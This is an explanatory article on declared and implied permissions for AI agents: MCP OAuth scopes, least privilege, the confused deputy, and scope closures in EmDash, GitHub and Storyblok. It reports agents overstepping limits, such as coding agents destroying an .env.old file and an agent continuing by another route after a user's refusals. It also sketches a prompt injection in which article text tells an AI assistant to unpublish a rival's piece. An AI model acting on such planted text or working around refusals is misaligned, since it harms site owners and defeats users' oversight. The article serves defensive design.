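# Declared and Implied Permissions for AI Agents, and the Intersection Rule

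## How an AI agent's request reaches protected data

An AI agent is a program in which a language model carries out a task for a person by repeatedly calling tools, such as to search a mailbox, open a message, and save a summary to a file. The data behind the tools belongs to someone, and a system of permissions determines which calls are allowed. A permission is the right to perform one kind of operation on a resource or class of resources, such as reading the articles on a website. People declare some permissions by name, in a policy or a request for access. Others follow from the declared ones by rule, as when the right to write includes the right to read. An agent acts for a user, with a credential that someone issued, so more than one party's limits may apply to it at once. The intersection rule lets the agent do only what every party allows.

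Most of the theory is older than AI agents. In the 1970s, designers of shared computers already had to let one person's program use another person's files without giving it access to everything, and their terms still apply. AI agents are new in that they choose their next action by reading text, some of which strangers wrote.

### One correction, from request to database

Suppose an editor asks an AI assistant to correct a date in a published article on her website. The site runs on EmDash, a content management system (software for writing and publishing a site's pages). EmDash has a built-in server for the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard for connecting AI applications to tool servers. EmDash's *MCP Server Reference* lists `content_get`, which fetches an article, `content_update`, which changes it, and `content_publish`, which puts the new version live. The assistant needs all three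 because edits to a published article go into a draft, and the public page doesn't change until someone publishes again.

Before the assistant can call any of them, it needs a credential. MCP uses OAuth, the web's usual way of letting a program use a person's account on another service without learning the password. In OAuth's terms, the editor is the resource owner, the application that runs the assistant is the client, and the MCP server that protects the articles is the resource server. An authorization server asks the editor for consent and issues access tokens, which are strings that the client sends as proof of what she granted. EmDash runs its authorization server on the same site as the MCP server, though the standard also allows a separate one.

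Under Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* (2026), the client first sends a request with no token, and the server refuses it with HTTP status 401 and the address of a metadata document that names the authorization server. The client then opens the authorization server's page in the editor's browser, with a request that specifies the server it wants to use and the scopes it wants. A scope is a named permission, or bundle of permissions, that a token carries; EmDash's reference lists seven, including `content:read`, `content:write` and `admin`. After the editor approves, the browser passes the client a code, which the client exchanges for a token. The client must also present a secret that it generated at the start, so someone who intercepts only the code can't get a token.

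Consent is the editor's first chance to limit the agent, but it is easy to miss. The Model Context Protocol recommends that clients request the scopes listed in the 401 response or, if it lists none, every scope in the server's metadata. This works if the metadata lists only a minimal set, as the standard describes it. But in EmDash's reference, the 401 response lists no scopes, and the metadata lists all seven, including `admin`, which grants full access. A client that followed the fallback would request control of the whole site to fix a date. The editor can refuse, and the standard also recommends, but does not require, that clients request only the scopes they need.

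Suppose the client asked for `content:read` and `content:write` and the editor agreed. She has her own login, and an administrator has assigned her the site's Editor role, which is a named set of permissions. The client has the token, and the model has no credential. The model receives the editor's request and a list of tools, then outputs the tool name `content_update` with the article's ID and the corrected text as arguments. The client turns this into an HTTP request, adds the token and sends it.

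Here a call can be checked before it leaves the application. Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026) recommends that a person always be able to deny a call, and that the client show them the arguments first. The server can also list only the tools that the token's scopes permit, so that `content_delete` is not listed for a read-only token. Leaving a tool off the list is only a convenience, so the server still has to check every call it receives.

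The server must then confirm that the token is valid, has not expired and was issued by the authorization server specifically for use at this server. If any check fails, the server returns another 401. Next, it checks whether the token has the required scope. If `content:write` is missing, EmDash returns an "Insufficient scope" error (the general MCP rule is HTTP status 403), and the client may ask the editor to grant the additional scope. For some tools, EmDash also checks the user's role. Reading the site's schema, which defines its content types and fields, requires at least the Editor role, and changing it requires the Admin role. EmDash sets no minimum role for content operations, such as correcting the date, and relies on the token's scopes instead.

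If the call passes, the server makes the change with its own access to the database. That access is far wider than the editor's request requires, because other tools on the server create and delete whole tables. From this point, only the server's code keeps the operation within what she granted.

The whole process repeats for `content_publish`. The July 2026 revision of the protocol removed sessions (Model Context Protocol, *Key Changes*, 2026), and every HTTP request must carry its own token. Tool servers that run on the user's machine and communicate with the client through standard input and output are an exception. Under MCP, these servers should skip the OAuth exchange and take their credentials from the environment, using whatever keys are already set up for them on the machine.

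### Identity, possession and ambient authority

Roles are one way to decide access based on who is asking. The simplest way is an access control list, which *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (Saltzer and Schroeder, 1975) defines as a list of the principals with access to some object. A principal is anything that can be given access, usually a person or a program. Role-based access control takes less work to maintain. An administrator decides once what an Editor may do, then assigns people to the role, so nobody has to update every article's list when a new editor arrives.

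Other systems decide by possession. They use capabilities, and a capability in Saltzer and Schroeder's glossary is "an unforgeable ticket" that proves its holder may have access to the object it names. The system asks what the caller holds and has no need to know who the caller is. A capability for the editor's correction would name that one article and the operations of reading, updating and publishing it. A program with that ticket could do those things to that article, and could not so much as refer to another one. (MCP's own documents also use the word "capability", for a feature that a server announces, such as support for tools. That sense has nothing to do with tickets.)

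An OAuth access token falls between the two. It works by possession, since a server will generally accept it from anyone who presents it, including a thief. But the scope `content:write` doesn't specify an article. The model supplies the article's ID separately as an argument, and the ID alone doesn't prove permission. Model Context Protocol applies the same distinction to the handles that servers issue to keep track of things between calls, such as a shopping basket. On a server with authentication, a handle is "a name, not a capability", and the server should check on every call that the caller is authorized to use it. On a server without authentication, anyone who knows the handle can use the basket, so the advice is to make the handle hard to guess and let it expire.

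A program uses ambient authority when its request names only an object and an operation, and the system finds the permission from the program's identity or role. Ordinary desktop software works this way. A word processor runs as its user, so it can open any file the user can open with just the file's name.

The editor's assistant is in much the same position. The model writes an article ID and the client attaches the same token whatever the ID is, so a call on the wrong article carries the same credentials as a call on the right one. The editor had one correction in mind when she gave her approval, but the request does not record this, and the server could not act on that information even if it were included.

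### Least privilege

The standard answer to how much the token should have allowed is the principle of least privilege: "every program should be granted the least privilege necessary to get its job done." Saltzer (1973) stated it this way in *The "Principle of Least Privilege" and Multics*, an internal note on an early time-sharing operating system, and credited the idea to David J. Edwards of the National Security Agency. Two years later, Saltzer and Schroeder included it among their design principles for protection systems and extended it from programs to users.

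The editor's job needs three operations on one article. The scope `content:write` allows the use of twelve EmDash tools on every article on the site, and one of those tools deletes items permanently. Even a careful editor with a careful client cannot get much closer to least privilege, because none of the seven scopes is limited to a single article.

Agents also make the principle harder to apply than it was for ordinary software. *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (Christodorescu, Fernandes and colleagues, 2025) compares them with phone apps. An app does a fixed set of things, so its developer can list the permissions in advance and a reviewer can compare the list with the code. An agent has no fixed purpose, so the permissions it needs change with each request. If a user tells it to comment on issue 745 in GitLab (a site where programmers track their work), it needs permission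 only to open that page and write in that comment box. Nobody could have known this before the user typed the request.

### The confused deputy

A program's excess permissions do no harm while it does only what the owner of those permissions wants. *The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988) describes a case from about eleven years earlier in which such permissions did cause harm, at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. None of the software involved was malicious, and the central program worked as written.

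Tymshare kept a compiler in a directory called SYSX. A user who ran it could name a file to receive debugging output. The compiler also recorded statistics on the use of language features in a file called (SYSX)STAT, so the staff gave it "home files license", a permission to write to any file in its own directory. That directory also held the company's billing records, in (SYSX)BILL. A user learned that name and gave it to the compiler as the file for debugging output. The operating system let the compiler open the file because it had the license, and the debugging output overwrote the billing records.

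Hardy explains the problems with the obvious fixes. Barring the compiler from writing outside the user's directory would stop people from sending output elsewhere, which they had good reasons to do. Barring it from SYSX would block users with legitimate access there, and the directory did not have that name when the programmers wrote the code. Barring it only from (SYSX)BILL would mean amending the compiler whenever a new sensitive file appeared. Hardy concludes that the compiler had authority from two sources, the user who invoked it and the license, and could not specify which one it was using for a given file. This made it a confused deputy, a program that someone tricks into using its own permissions for a person who lacks them.

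Tymshare tried a system call that let a program choose between its two authorities. This helped with the compiler, but some applications needed more than two. Hardy prefers capabilities, which combine a reference to a file with the right to use it. The compiler would hold one capability for the statistics file, and the user would supply another for the debugging output. A user without access to (SYSX)BILL would have no capability for it to supply, and so could not begin the attack. Hardy was not a neutral witness, since he was senior architect at Key Logic, whose KeyKOS operating system he presents as built on capabilities. He also calls the story "nearly true". But his diagnosis does not depend on KeyKOS. In an ambient system, a file's name and the right to write to it reach the program separately, and the program combines them.

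In a prompt injection attack, someone places instructions in material that an AI agent will read while working, such as a web page, an email or a code comment, so that the agent follows them as if its user had given them. The attack works because the agent's model receives the user's request and the retrieved material as one body of text, with no reliable mark of who wrote which part.

Suppose a contributor has left a line in the editor's article telling any AI assistant to unpublish a rival's piece. `content_get` returns that line along with the wrong date. If the model follows the instruction, the client sends `content_unpublish` with the editor's token. The request passes every check on the server because the token is valid, is meant for this server and carries `content:write`, even though the editor never asked for it and the contributor may have had no right to unpublish anything. The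 contributor can influence which tool the agent calls, on what, and how many times, while Hardy's attacker controlled only a single file name.

Christodorescu and colleagues give two reasons to doubt that training models to ignore such lines can be enough. First, models behave probabilistically, so even if a guard correctly refuses 99 percent of bad requests, an attacker can look for the other one percent. Second, a model can't disregard every instruction it comes across, because agents depend on some of them. A tool's description, for example, is outside text that tells the model what to do. The researchers favor fixed checks outside the model, but warn that a provable defense around a probabilistic component may be impossible. The confirmation prompt in the client is also outside the model, but its protection depends on the editor still paying attention at the twentieth prompt of the day.

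The name on the consent screen does not fully show what a token permits when it reaches the server. A later edition of the EmDash reference adds separate scopes for managing taxonomies (the site's categories and tags) and menus. In that edition, `content:write` implicitly includes both, so that older tokens keep working. Model Context Protocol requires servers to account for such hierarchies, in which a broad scope implies narrower ones.

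An agent's access may be limited by the user's permissions, its own, or its token's. According to EmDash's reference, the token's scopes govern content operations. Strapi, the maker of another content management system, says that it limits each agent's token to the permissions of the person who owns it, and reduces the token's permissions when that person's roles change. If the editor lost her role, Strapi's rule would therefore reduce her assistant's permissions too, while EmDash's published rule for content gives no reason why the assistant could not keep editing.

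## Explicit declaration: what it states and what it costs

A permission is explicitly declared when someone has listed it by name, a person entitled to grant it has approved that entry, and the system refuses anything not listed. Without that refusal, the program could do things its list leaves out, so the list would only describe what the developer had in mind, and the person approving it would learn nothing about the program's limits.

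### One correction, declared three ways

The declaration needed to correct the editor's article depends on what makes the change. A plugin, which is software installed on the site, has a manifest, a file where its developer lists the permissions it needs. An assistant that connects from outside requests OAuth scopes. If the authorization server supports the OAuth extension Rich Authorization Requests, the assistant can instead send a structured request that names the operations and the article.

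| Form | Who writes it | Declaration for this task | What it allows beyond the task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plugin manifest | The developer, before anyone installs the plugin | `content:write` | Creating, changing and deleting any content on the site |
| OAuth scopes | The client, when it asks for a token | `content:read` and `content:write` | Every tool that those scopes unlock, on every article |
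| Structured request | The client, when it asks for a token | Read, update and publish article 212 | Any other change to article 212 |

The manifest and the scopes are about equally broad here, but the developer had to write the manifest without knowing which site would install the plugin or which article would need correcting. The client has both pieces of information when it requests a token, but only the structured request lets it specify the article. Even then, an assistant with permission to update article 212 could replace the whole text when it should only change the date.

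### What an EmDash plugin can reach

EmDash's plugin system passes all three tests, at least while its sandbox is running. EmDash calls a plugin's declared permissions "capabilities", but they are names on a list, not the unforgeable tickets that Saltzer and Schroeder described. A plugin that checked dates against an outside reference service would declare `content:write` and `network:request`, and put the service's address in a separate list of allowed hosts.

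According to EmDash's *Capabilities and security*, a sandboxed plugin reaches the site only through an object called `ctx`, which EmDash fills in from the plugin's declarations. A plugin that declared no content permission gets no `ctx.content`, so its code has no function to call to read an article. An MCP server, by comparison, may receive a forbidden call and must reject it, so its protection depends on a correct check behind every tool. The sandbox also blocks direct network access and hides the server's files and environment variables, so the plugin can't get around the missing functions. If a plugin declared `network:request`, EmDash checks each address against the list of allowed hosts before the request leaves the sandbox.

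The site's operator sees the declared list in a consent dialog when installing a plugin from the marketplace. If an update adds a capability, EmDash shows the operator the difference and holds the new version back until they approve it. A plugin that only read articles can't start sending them elsewhere after an update without that approval. But the dialog compares only the lists, not the code, so it doesn't show when an update uses an existing capability in a new way.

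EmDash acknowledges limits on what its permission system can enforce. A plugin with `content:write` can edit any content, including content it didn't create, and only a person auditing the code can tell what it does within that permission. A plugin that sends notifications to an address the operator will enter later can't list that address in its manifest, so EmDash offers `network:request:unrestricted`, which skips the host check. On a server with no sandbox available, EmDash skips sandboxed plugins at startup, but the operator can choose to run them in the main process. The plugin's declared permissions and the approval step don't change, but it can then call the network directly and read environment variables whatever its manifest lists.

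### One action on one resource

Lodderstedt, Richer and Campbell, in *RFC 9396*, define Rich Authorization Requests because scopes suit only coarse permissions. A scope can express "read access to the profile" well enough. It can't express a transfer of 45 euros to one particular merchant. Their extension adds a parameter, `authorization_details`, that holds a list of structured objects. For the date correction, one such object might be:

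```
{
  "type": "article_edit",
  "actions": ["read", "update", "publish"],
  "identifier": "article-212"
}
```

The `type` here is invented. Each service defines its own types and the fields they may contain. When an object lists several values in several fields, the request covers every combination of them. An object with the actions read and write and the data types contacts and photos covers four permissions, including the right to change contacts. A client that only needs to read contacts and change photos has to send two separate objects, which together cover two permissions.

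The standard requires the authorization server to reject a request that contains an unknown type, an unknown field or an invalid value. Without this rule, if a client misspelled the name of a field meant to limit a payment to 50 euros, the server might ignore the field and issue a token with no limit.

The user can also supply details the client doesn't know. In an example from Lodderstedt and colleagues, a client asks to read a medical record without knowing its number. The user picks the record on the consent screen, and the server writes that number into the permission it grants.

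A request this specific gives the user something to judge. Auth0's *Why AI Agents Need Their Own Permission Model* (2026) contrasts a generic prompt to approve access to billing with one to approve a $2,000 refund to a named customer for a named order. (Auth0 sells authorization services, including for this kind of approval.) Biometric Update's *A verified user doesn’t give an AI agent unlimited authority* describes an employee who wants to view a dashboard. Her confirmation covers one agent, her own account, one dashboard and the submission of one request for viewing access. A different dashboard or a higher access level needs a new confirmation. When she later tells the agent that the dashboard's owner is away and asks it to give her access directly, the application blocks the agent's attempt.

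But the format doesn't determine what an employee may delegate to an agent, as Biometric Update points out. It also doesn't prevent one permission from including another. For example, a service may define "write" so that it includes reading. Because each service sets its own meanings, Lodderstedt and colleagues offer no standard way to tell whether one request is narrower than another.

Explicit declaration also takes a lot of work. For each type, someone has to define the fields, design the consent screen and program the resource server to interpret the result. The standard has no machine-readable description of types, so the client's developer has to learn about each one some other way. *OAuth 2.0 RAR Metadata and Error Signaling* (Zehavi, 2026) proposes such a description, along with an error message that lists the missing details for the client. Without something like it, clients rely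 on agreements made outside the protocol, which is tolerable between a bank and a payment company that have a contract but much less practical for an AI application connecting to a tool server for the first time.

### AC4A: permissions computed at run time

In AC4A (2026), a research framework for controlling agents' access, the user instead grants permissions on resources, and the system determines during each call which of those permissions the call requires.

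Each application arranges its resources in a tree. A calendar, for example, has years, which contain months, which contain days. A permission pairs a place in the tree with an action, such as reading June 2026, and a permission on a month covers all its days. The application also supplies two functions. The first takes a tool call with its actual arguments and returns permissions sufficient for it, so for a request for events from January 1 to January 31, 2024, it returns "read January 2024". AC4A uses the second to subtract whatever the user's existing grants cover from those permissions. If nothing remains, the call goes through. Otherwise, AC4A blocks it and shows the user the missing permissions they would have to add.

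The same grants apply to agents that use a web browser. A configuration file links parts of a page to resources and actions. Before the agent sees the page, AC4A puts a dark box over the parts that the agent has no permission for. For example, it can hide a "Save" button from an agent that may only read. However, a page element that the file doesn't mention stays visible and needs no permission. The AC4A paper defends this by arguing that most elements are headings, logos and the like. But on web pages the framework therefore allows anything the file leaves out, and a site redesign could expose a protected element by changing the markup that the file relies on.

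The evaluation consists of two demonstrations using GPT-5.4-mini. In the first, an agent plays tic-tac-toe on a site that stores past games. The agent needed read permission to list the games and a second permission to delete them. The second demonstration uses three applications: Outlook's calendar, the travel site Expedia and a payment wallet. With permission to read June 2026 in the calendar, the agent could check that month, but AC4A blocked it from reading July or adding an event on June 29. The agent could search for flights with a read permission, but it needed a separate permission specific to flight DL 1847 to book it, and another to read the credit card. The results were the same whether the agent used the applications' APIs or the browser.

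These demonstrations test whether AC4A blocks forbidden requests. The researchers triggered those requests by hand, and the demonstrations don't measure how often agents finish ordinary tasks under such grants or how often users choose suitable grants. The framework also relies on each application to describe its own calls correctly. If a calendar reports that a call needs only January when it actually reads until mid-February, AC4A enforces the wrong limit. Some simple rules also don't fit in a tree. To allow purchases under $200, a developer would have to model "checkout under 200 dollars" as a separate resource.

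### Too many names, too early

The $200 rule illustrates a general problem. A permission system needs a name or a field for every distinction it should enforce, and the number of names grows quickly. A site with 1,000 articles and three operations on each would need 3,000 scopes to cover every combination separately. Auth0 describes a support agent whose job is to issue small goodwill refunds but who can refund $10,000, because `billing:write` is the only billing scope available. A scope for refunds under $50 would fix this case, but Auth0 advises against writing such limits into scopes because it would cause an "explosion of scopes". It recommends checking the amount against a central policy when the agent makes the call.

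Fine-grained names don't guarantee narrow permissions either, since people can grant them in bulk. *Permissions on the Loose* (2026) examined 789 serverless applications, which are made of small functions that a cloud provider runs on demand. Cloud platforms offer very detailed permissions for these applications, but developers often use wildcards, patterns that grant a whole group at once. With wildcards expanded, the applications held 538,390 permissions, of which an automated analysis judged only 1,896 necessary. These totals can mislead, because one wildcard may expand into thousands of permissions. The analysis found excess permissions in 47.7 percent of the applications, a less dramatic result. None of the applications were AI agents, but their developers had finished code they could read, an advantage that an agent's developer lacks.

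Christodorescu and colleagues argued that an agent's needs depend on a request that nobody has typed yet. Users could in theory state the limits with each request, but *Overeager Coding Agents* (2026) notes that they rarely list which actions are off-limits, so the agent has to infer this from context. In one of its examples, three of four coding agents destroyed a file named `.env.old` that they should have left alone. Models can't yet reliably write the list either. *From Procedures to Permissions* (2026) cites the AuthBench benchmark, on which coding agents often left out permissions that a task needed and included ones that it didn't.

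A developer who can't predict the task has to choose between a short list of permissions, which will interrupt the agent whenever it needs something more, and a long one, which will cover actions that most tasks never need. Participants in *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of how software practitioners make permission decisions, said that with the longer list, agents did more than they were asked while staying inside the workspace participants had opened to them.

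### Declared permissions against used ones

Android apps gave researchers an early chance to check declarations on a large scale. An Android app can't use a protected function unless its manifest requests the permission for it. In 2011, researchers built Stowaway, a tool that worked out which permissions an app needed from the system functions it called. They ran it on 940 apps and found that about one-third requested more permissions than they needed. They also found signs that developers were trying to follow least privilege but sometimes failed because the documentation didn't explain which function needed which permission.

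Agent skills show the opposite error. A skill is a folder of written instructions, often with scripts, that an agent loads to do a particular kind of job. Its author may list tools in the header of the main file. *Beyond Maliciousness* (Pandey, Singh and colleagues, 2026) compared these lists with the contents of 6,309 skills from two marketplaces. Of the 6,061 skills whose headers could be parsed, only 770 declared any tools. Of those, 59 percent left out something the skill could do and 39 percent listed something it had no use for; some did both. The declaration matched the contents in 22 percent.

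Pandey and colleagues attribute the reversal to how each system uses the list. An Android developer who forgets a permission ships a broken app, so asking for too much is the safer mistake. A skill's list only names tools that the agent may use without asking for confirmation, and in at least one major agent every other tool remains available. An author can leave out shell access (the ability to run any command on the machine) and the skill will still work. The format also has no term for reading passwords and keys, so authors can't declare that access.

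An incomplete list makes the skill look narrower than it is, but the agent still asks the user for confirmation before using an unlisted tool. An excessive list is rarer among skills, but it is the only one of the two errors that changes what the agent may do without asking, because it removes confirmations the user would otherwise have seen.

The exact percentages are uncertain. Three of the five researchers work for Metano Labs, the company that built the scanner, and nobody outside has validated its labels. A language model inferred what each skill could do from its files, so if it wrongly inferred a capability, the skill's declaration would count as incomplete. Test runs also suggest that declarations are often incomplete, though the sample was small. Of 91 declaring skills that used a comparable kind of access when the researchers ran them, 54 used a kind they hadn't declared. But most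 skills ran only once and without a control, so some of that activity may have come from the agent that ran them.

*SkillScope* (2026) instead compared each skill's privileges with what the user's task required, and confirmed excess privileges in 6,590 of 68,312 skills, just under 10%. A skill that declares shell access and uses it for something the task doesn't require has an accurate declaration but is still over-privileged.

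Li, Li and colleagues (2025), in *We Urgently Need Privilege Management in MCP*, measured only the privileges that MCP servers use. Of the 2,562 applications they analyzed, 1,438 used network functions and 1,237 used system resources such as processes. They warn that any plugin can inherit broad system privileges with little isolation. A program that inherits its user's privileges has no declaration to compare with its behavior, so these figures indicate how much a manifest would have to cover.

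### Approval without reading

Where a declaration does restrict an agent, its value depends on somebody reading it. Coding agents usually ask for approval one command at a time, and Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that Claude Code users approve 97 percent of these prompts. Most of the commands are probably harmless, so that figure alone doesn't prove carelessness. Users are willing to say no, since they reject 39 percent of the agent's plans. But they may reject a plan because they want a different design, not because it looks unsafe.

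A controlled test gives better evidence. Anthropic hired 1,053 paid testers through a research vendor and, partway through each session, replaced the text of one prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6 percent, refused it. The refusal rate fell from about 17 percent early in a session to about 5 percent after 50 or more prompts. Anthropic had an interest in the result, because it published these figures to justify replacing the prompts with an automatic check. The testers also worked in a test environment, where mistakes had no consequences for them. Low stakes could explain a low rate overall, but they don't easily explain the decline, since the stakes were just as low at the start. The decline is an example of approval fatigue, in which people who have to answer many prompts stop evaluating them.

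Tired users then make their approvals permanent. By June 2026, according to Anthropic, 49.5 percent of active users of the command-line version had written a rule to allow some shell commands without asking. Five percent allowed every command, and another 43 percent allowed programs such as Python to run with any input, which is nearly as broad because a Python script can do almost anything the user can. Such a rule passes the first two tests for a declared permission, since it has a name and an approval, but it leaves the system almost nothing to refuse.

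*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examines 290 reports of agents mishandling files. Problems with user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80, the user had turned on automatic approval, and in 31 the prompt didn't provide enough information to judge (some reports fall into both groups). For example, a prompt to run `python3 setup.py` looks routine, but approving it authorizes whatever code the script contains. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) finds that most approval prompts in current products similarly show a raw command on a single line. Products have more informative displays, such as a before-and-after comparison of a file, but they use them for file edits and overall plans and seldom for commands.

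A user who reads requests carefully and refuses them may still not get what they intended. One person interviewed for *Let the Agent Do It?* refused several requests in a row, but the agent continued by another route. The interviewee couldn't tell whether the agent still respected the limit they had tried to set. Their refusals applied to particular commands, and they had no way to declare the outcome they wanted to prevent.

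## Implied scopes and the rules that create them

An implied scope is an unlisted permission that a system grants because it treats a listed permission as including it. In EmDash, for example, `content:write` includes managing menus. What the editor's assistant may do therefore depends on both the list she approved and the server's rules for interpreting it. Those rules are in the server's code and documentation, and nobody asks her to approve them.

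### Five kinds of rule

The most familiar rule is hierarchy, under which permission for a stronger operation on a resource includes permission for the weaker ones. Forgejo, a program for hosting code repositories, has a read scope and a write scope for each group of functions in its API. According to Forgejo's *Access Token scope*, the read scope allows GET requests, which fetch data, and the write scope allows both GET requests and requests that create, change and delete data. A program that requested only the write scope can therefore read everything in the group.

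Under bundling, one name covers many operations that have no natural ranking. In GitHub's *Scopes for OAuth apps*, for example, the scope `repo` gives access to code, commit statuses, invitations, collaborators and webhooks (automatic messages to other services). It also lets a program manage an organization's projects and team memberships, which few people would guess from the name. GitHub describes `repo` as "full access", but deleting a repository requires a separate scope, `delete_repo`.

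Some bundles have no fixed contents. DigitalOcean's *api:write* describes a scope that automatically extends to new API endpoints as the cloud provider adds them. *Scopes*, from the document-sharing service Papermark, describes two similar scopes. `apis.read` covers all current and future read scopes, and `apis.all` covers all current and future read and write scopes. Someone who creates a token with one of these scopes approves operations that don't exist yet.

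Role inheritance applies to people's roles, but it can affect what a token can do when the server also checks the role of the person behind it. Ravi Sandhu and colleagues described role hierarchies in a family of models in 1996, and the US National Institute of Standards and Technology later included them in its proposed standard. A senior role inherits every permission of the roles below it. The hierarchy can branch, so two roles may each have permissions that the other lacks, while a third inherits from both.

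EmDash uses a single ladder. In the later edition of its reference, EmDash gives each role a number and each operation a minimum:

| Role | What it adds to the roles below it |
|---|---|
| Subscriber (10) | Reading published content |
| Contributor (20) | Reading drafts and creating content |
| Author (30) | Editing, deleting and publishing one's own content |
| Editor (40) | Publishing other people's content, managing menus and taxonomies, reading the schema and settings |
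| Admin (50) | Changing the schema and settings |

No list anywhere says that an Editor may create an article. It follows because 40 is more than 20. The ladder is easy to check, but it can't describe someone who looks after the menus and has no business publishing other people's articles, because both rights begin at Editor. (Under this edition, unlike the older one, correcting an article takes both the right scope and a user with a high enough role.)

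A compatibility rule appears when a service splits an old scope into narrower ones but the old scope still grants everything it did before. EmDash did this with `content:write`. A default rule applies when the list of scopes is empty or missing. For years, access tokens for Storyblok, another content management system, had no scopes, and each gave full access to everything its owner had.

One name can fall under several of these rules. For example, EmDash's `admin` is both the top of a hierarchy and a bundle of everything on the site. It still matters which rules apply, because they behave differently over time. "Write includes read" keeps the same meaning, while an open-ended bundle grows even if nobody changes the token. A compatibility rule is needed only while old tokens are in use, though it may well remain after they are gone.

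### Computing a closure

Apart from defaults, all of these rules fit one notation. Write q ≤ p when everyone who holds permission p also holds q, so that `read:org` ≤ `write:org`. Every permission implies itself, and implication carries through a chain: if r ≤ q and q ≤ p, then r ≤ p. The closure of a declared set S is everything that some member of S implies:

cl(S) = { q : q ≤ p for some p in S }

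The full set of scopes can be computed by starting with the declared names, adding whatever each one directly implies, and repeating this for the additions until a round adds nothing.

GitHub's MCP server, which lets AI applications work with GitHub, contains a small table of direct implications:

```
repo            implies  public_repo, security_events
admin:org       implies  write:org, read:org
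write:org       implies  read:org
project         implies  read:project
write:packages  implies  read:packages
user            implies  read:user, user:email
```

Take a token with S = {`admin:org`, `user`, `gist`}. In the first round, `admin:org` adds `write:org` and `read:org`, `user` adds `read:user` and `user:email`, and `gist` adds nothing. In the second round, `write:org` implies `read:org`, which is already there, and the other additions imply nothing further. The closure is

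cl(S) = {`admin:org`, `write:org`, `read:org`, `user`, `read:user`, `user:email`, `gist`}

so three declared names give seven permissions. The server's own function for expanding a token's scopes performs only the first round. That is enough here because the table lists `read:org` directly under `admin:org`. Without that entry, `read:org` would appear only in the second round.

The server uses the result to choose which tools to offer. GitHub (2026) announced that, for its older type of personal access token, the server reads the token's scopes and hides tools that the token can't use. If the server compared names without expanding them, it would hide tools that need only `public_repo` when the token has `repo`.

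The closure always contains the declared set, and adding a name to S never removes anything from the closure. Removing a name from S may not restrict the agent at all. For example, if an administrator removes `read:org` from a token that also has `admin:org`, the token can still do everything it could before. Every implied permission also traces back to a single declared one, so the notation cannot represent a power that arises only when an agent holds two permissions together.

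A closure also depends on which table of rules one uses. According to a comment in the code of GitHub Classroom, a tool for setting programming assignments, `user` means `read:user`, `user:email` and `user:follow`. The MCP server's table omits `user:follow`, probably because none of its tools require it. Each table is adequate for its own program, but an auditor who used the MCP server's table would miss `user:follow` when computing the closure for a token with `user`.

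### The shortest list with the same closure

GitHub also uses the rules to shorten lists of scopes. If a client requests `user`, `gist` and `user:email`, GitHub saves a token with only `user` and `gist`, because `user` already includes `user:email`. GitHub calls the result a normalized list. Normalizing drops every member of S that another member implies, which leaves cl(S) unchanged. Papermark does the same with its presets, so a token created with `apis.all` and several narrower scopes keeps only `apis.all`.

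Normalization doesn't remove any of the token's permissions, but it can cause errors in programs that read the list of scopes. GitHub returns a token's scopes in a response header. A client that looks there for `user:email` won't find it if normalization removed it, and may wrongly treat the token as unable to read the user's email addresses. GitHub Classroom simplifies this kind of check by expanding the list again first.

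After normalization, the saved list doesn't show whether the client asked for `user:email` by name or received it only through `user`. If GitHub moved email access out of `user`, it could not tell from the token alone which clients had explicitly requested that access.

### EmDash splits `content:write`

In EmDash's older reference, `content:write` covers both editing articles and creating taxonomy terms. Version 0.8.0 of EmDash's authentication package added two narrower scopes, `taxonomies:manage` and `menus:manage`, so a program that only rearranges the navigation menu no longer needs permission to edit articles.

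The split created a problem for personal access tokens, which a user creates once in the admin panel and pastes into a script or an AI application that may then run unattended for months. If EmDash had moved menus out of `content:write`, a script that updated the menu every night would have stopped working. So `content:write` still covers both content and menus, and according to EmDash's release note, this applies to both the MCP server and the site's ordinary web API. `content:write` implies `menus:manage`, but a token with only `menus:manage` can't create or edit content.

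The rule applies to every token with `content:write`, regardless of age, so a token created today also gets access to menus. EmDash advises people to request the narrower scopes for new tokens. This helps a client that only manages menus, but not the editor's assistant, which needs `content:write` to correct a date and cannot request article editing alone. If EmDash keeps tokens' scope lists on the server, it could have avoided this by adding the two new scopes to every existing token once. Old scripts would have kept working, and `content:write` could then have become narrower for new tokens.

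The older reference lists tools for reading menus but none for changing them. The later edition also has four tools that create, relabel, delete and refill menus, and two that update and delete taxonomy terms. According to EmDash, an old `content:write` token already allowed these changes through the web API. But an assistant connected through MCP had no tools for making them until these were added.

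The compatibility rule preserves scopes but does not affect roles. In the older reference, creating a taxonomy term required `content:write` and no particular role. The later edition requires at least the Editor role. If both editions describe the software accurately, an Author's old `content:write` token still implies `taxonomies:manage`, but the server now refuses the call because of the Author's role.

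One release earlier, EmDash had made the opposite choice. Version 0.7.0 added a separate permission for reading drafts, `content:read_drafts`, and gave it only to Contributors and above. According to the release note, Subscribers kept `content:read` for published articles but could no longer see drafts, scheduled items or the trash. EmDash evidently considered the earlier, broader access a mistake. A team that splits a permission needs more than its name to decide whether people relied on the old access or had received it by accident.

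### Storyblok ends its unscoped tokens

Storyblok had a larger version of the same problem, because its old tokens had no scopes. Each gave full read and write access to every space its owner had (a space holds one project's content). A token that an automated build process used to publish stories in one space could delete components in all the others. It could also change billing or user management, according to Storyblok's *Scoped Personal Access Tokens*. Storyblok's MCP server lets AI assistants use the same tokens, so an assistant misled by a prompt injection could do all of this.

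Since May 29, 2026, anyone creating a Storyblok personal access token has to choose its scopes, which follow a hierarchy of read, write and publish. Billing, user management and similar functions are off by default. Older, unscoped tokens keep working for a transition period, during which their owners can rename or revoke them but not copy them. Storyblok will revoke any that remain on December 7, 2026, even those set to expire later (*Legacy unscoped Personal Access Tokens Sunset on December 7, 2026*). The original deadline was November 30 (*Legacy unscoped Personal Access Tokens Sunset on November 30, 2026*), and the company's changelog still lists that date.

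Storyblok's customers have to find and replace every old token before the deadline, including those in scripts whose authors have left. EmDash spared its users this work by keeping the broad meaning of `content:write`, with no end date. Storyblok's users can still create a token with full access, but they now have to select "Full user permissions", so the permission is declared rather than implied.

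A person creating a token must select at least one scope, but the spaces setting defaults to "All spaces". Someone who limits a token to publishing stories but skips the spaces setting gets a token that can publish stories in every space.

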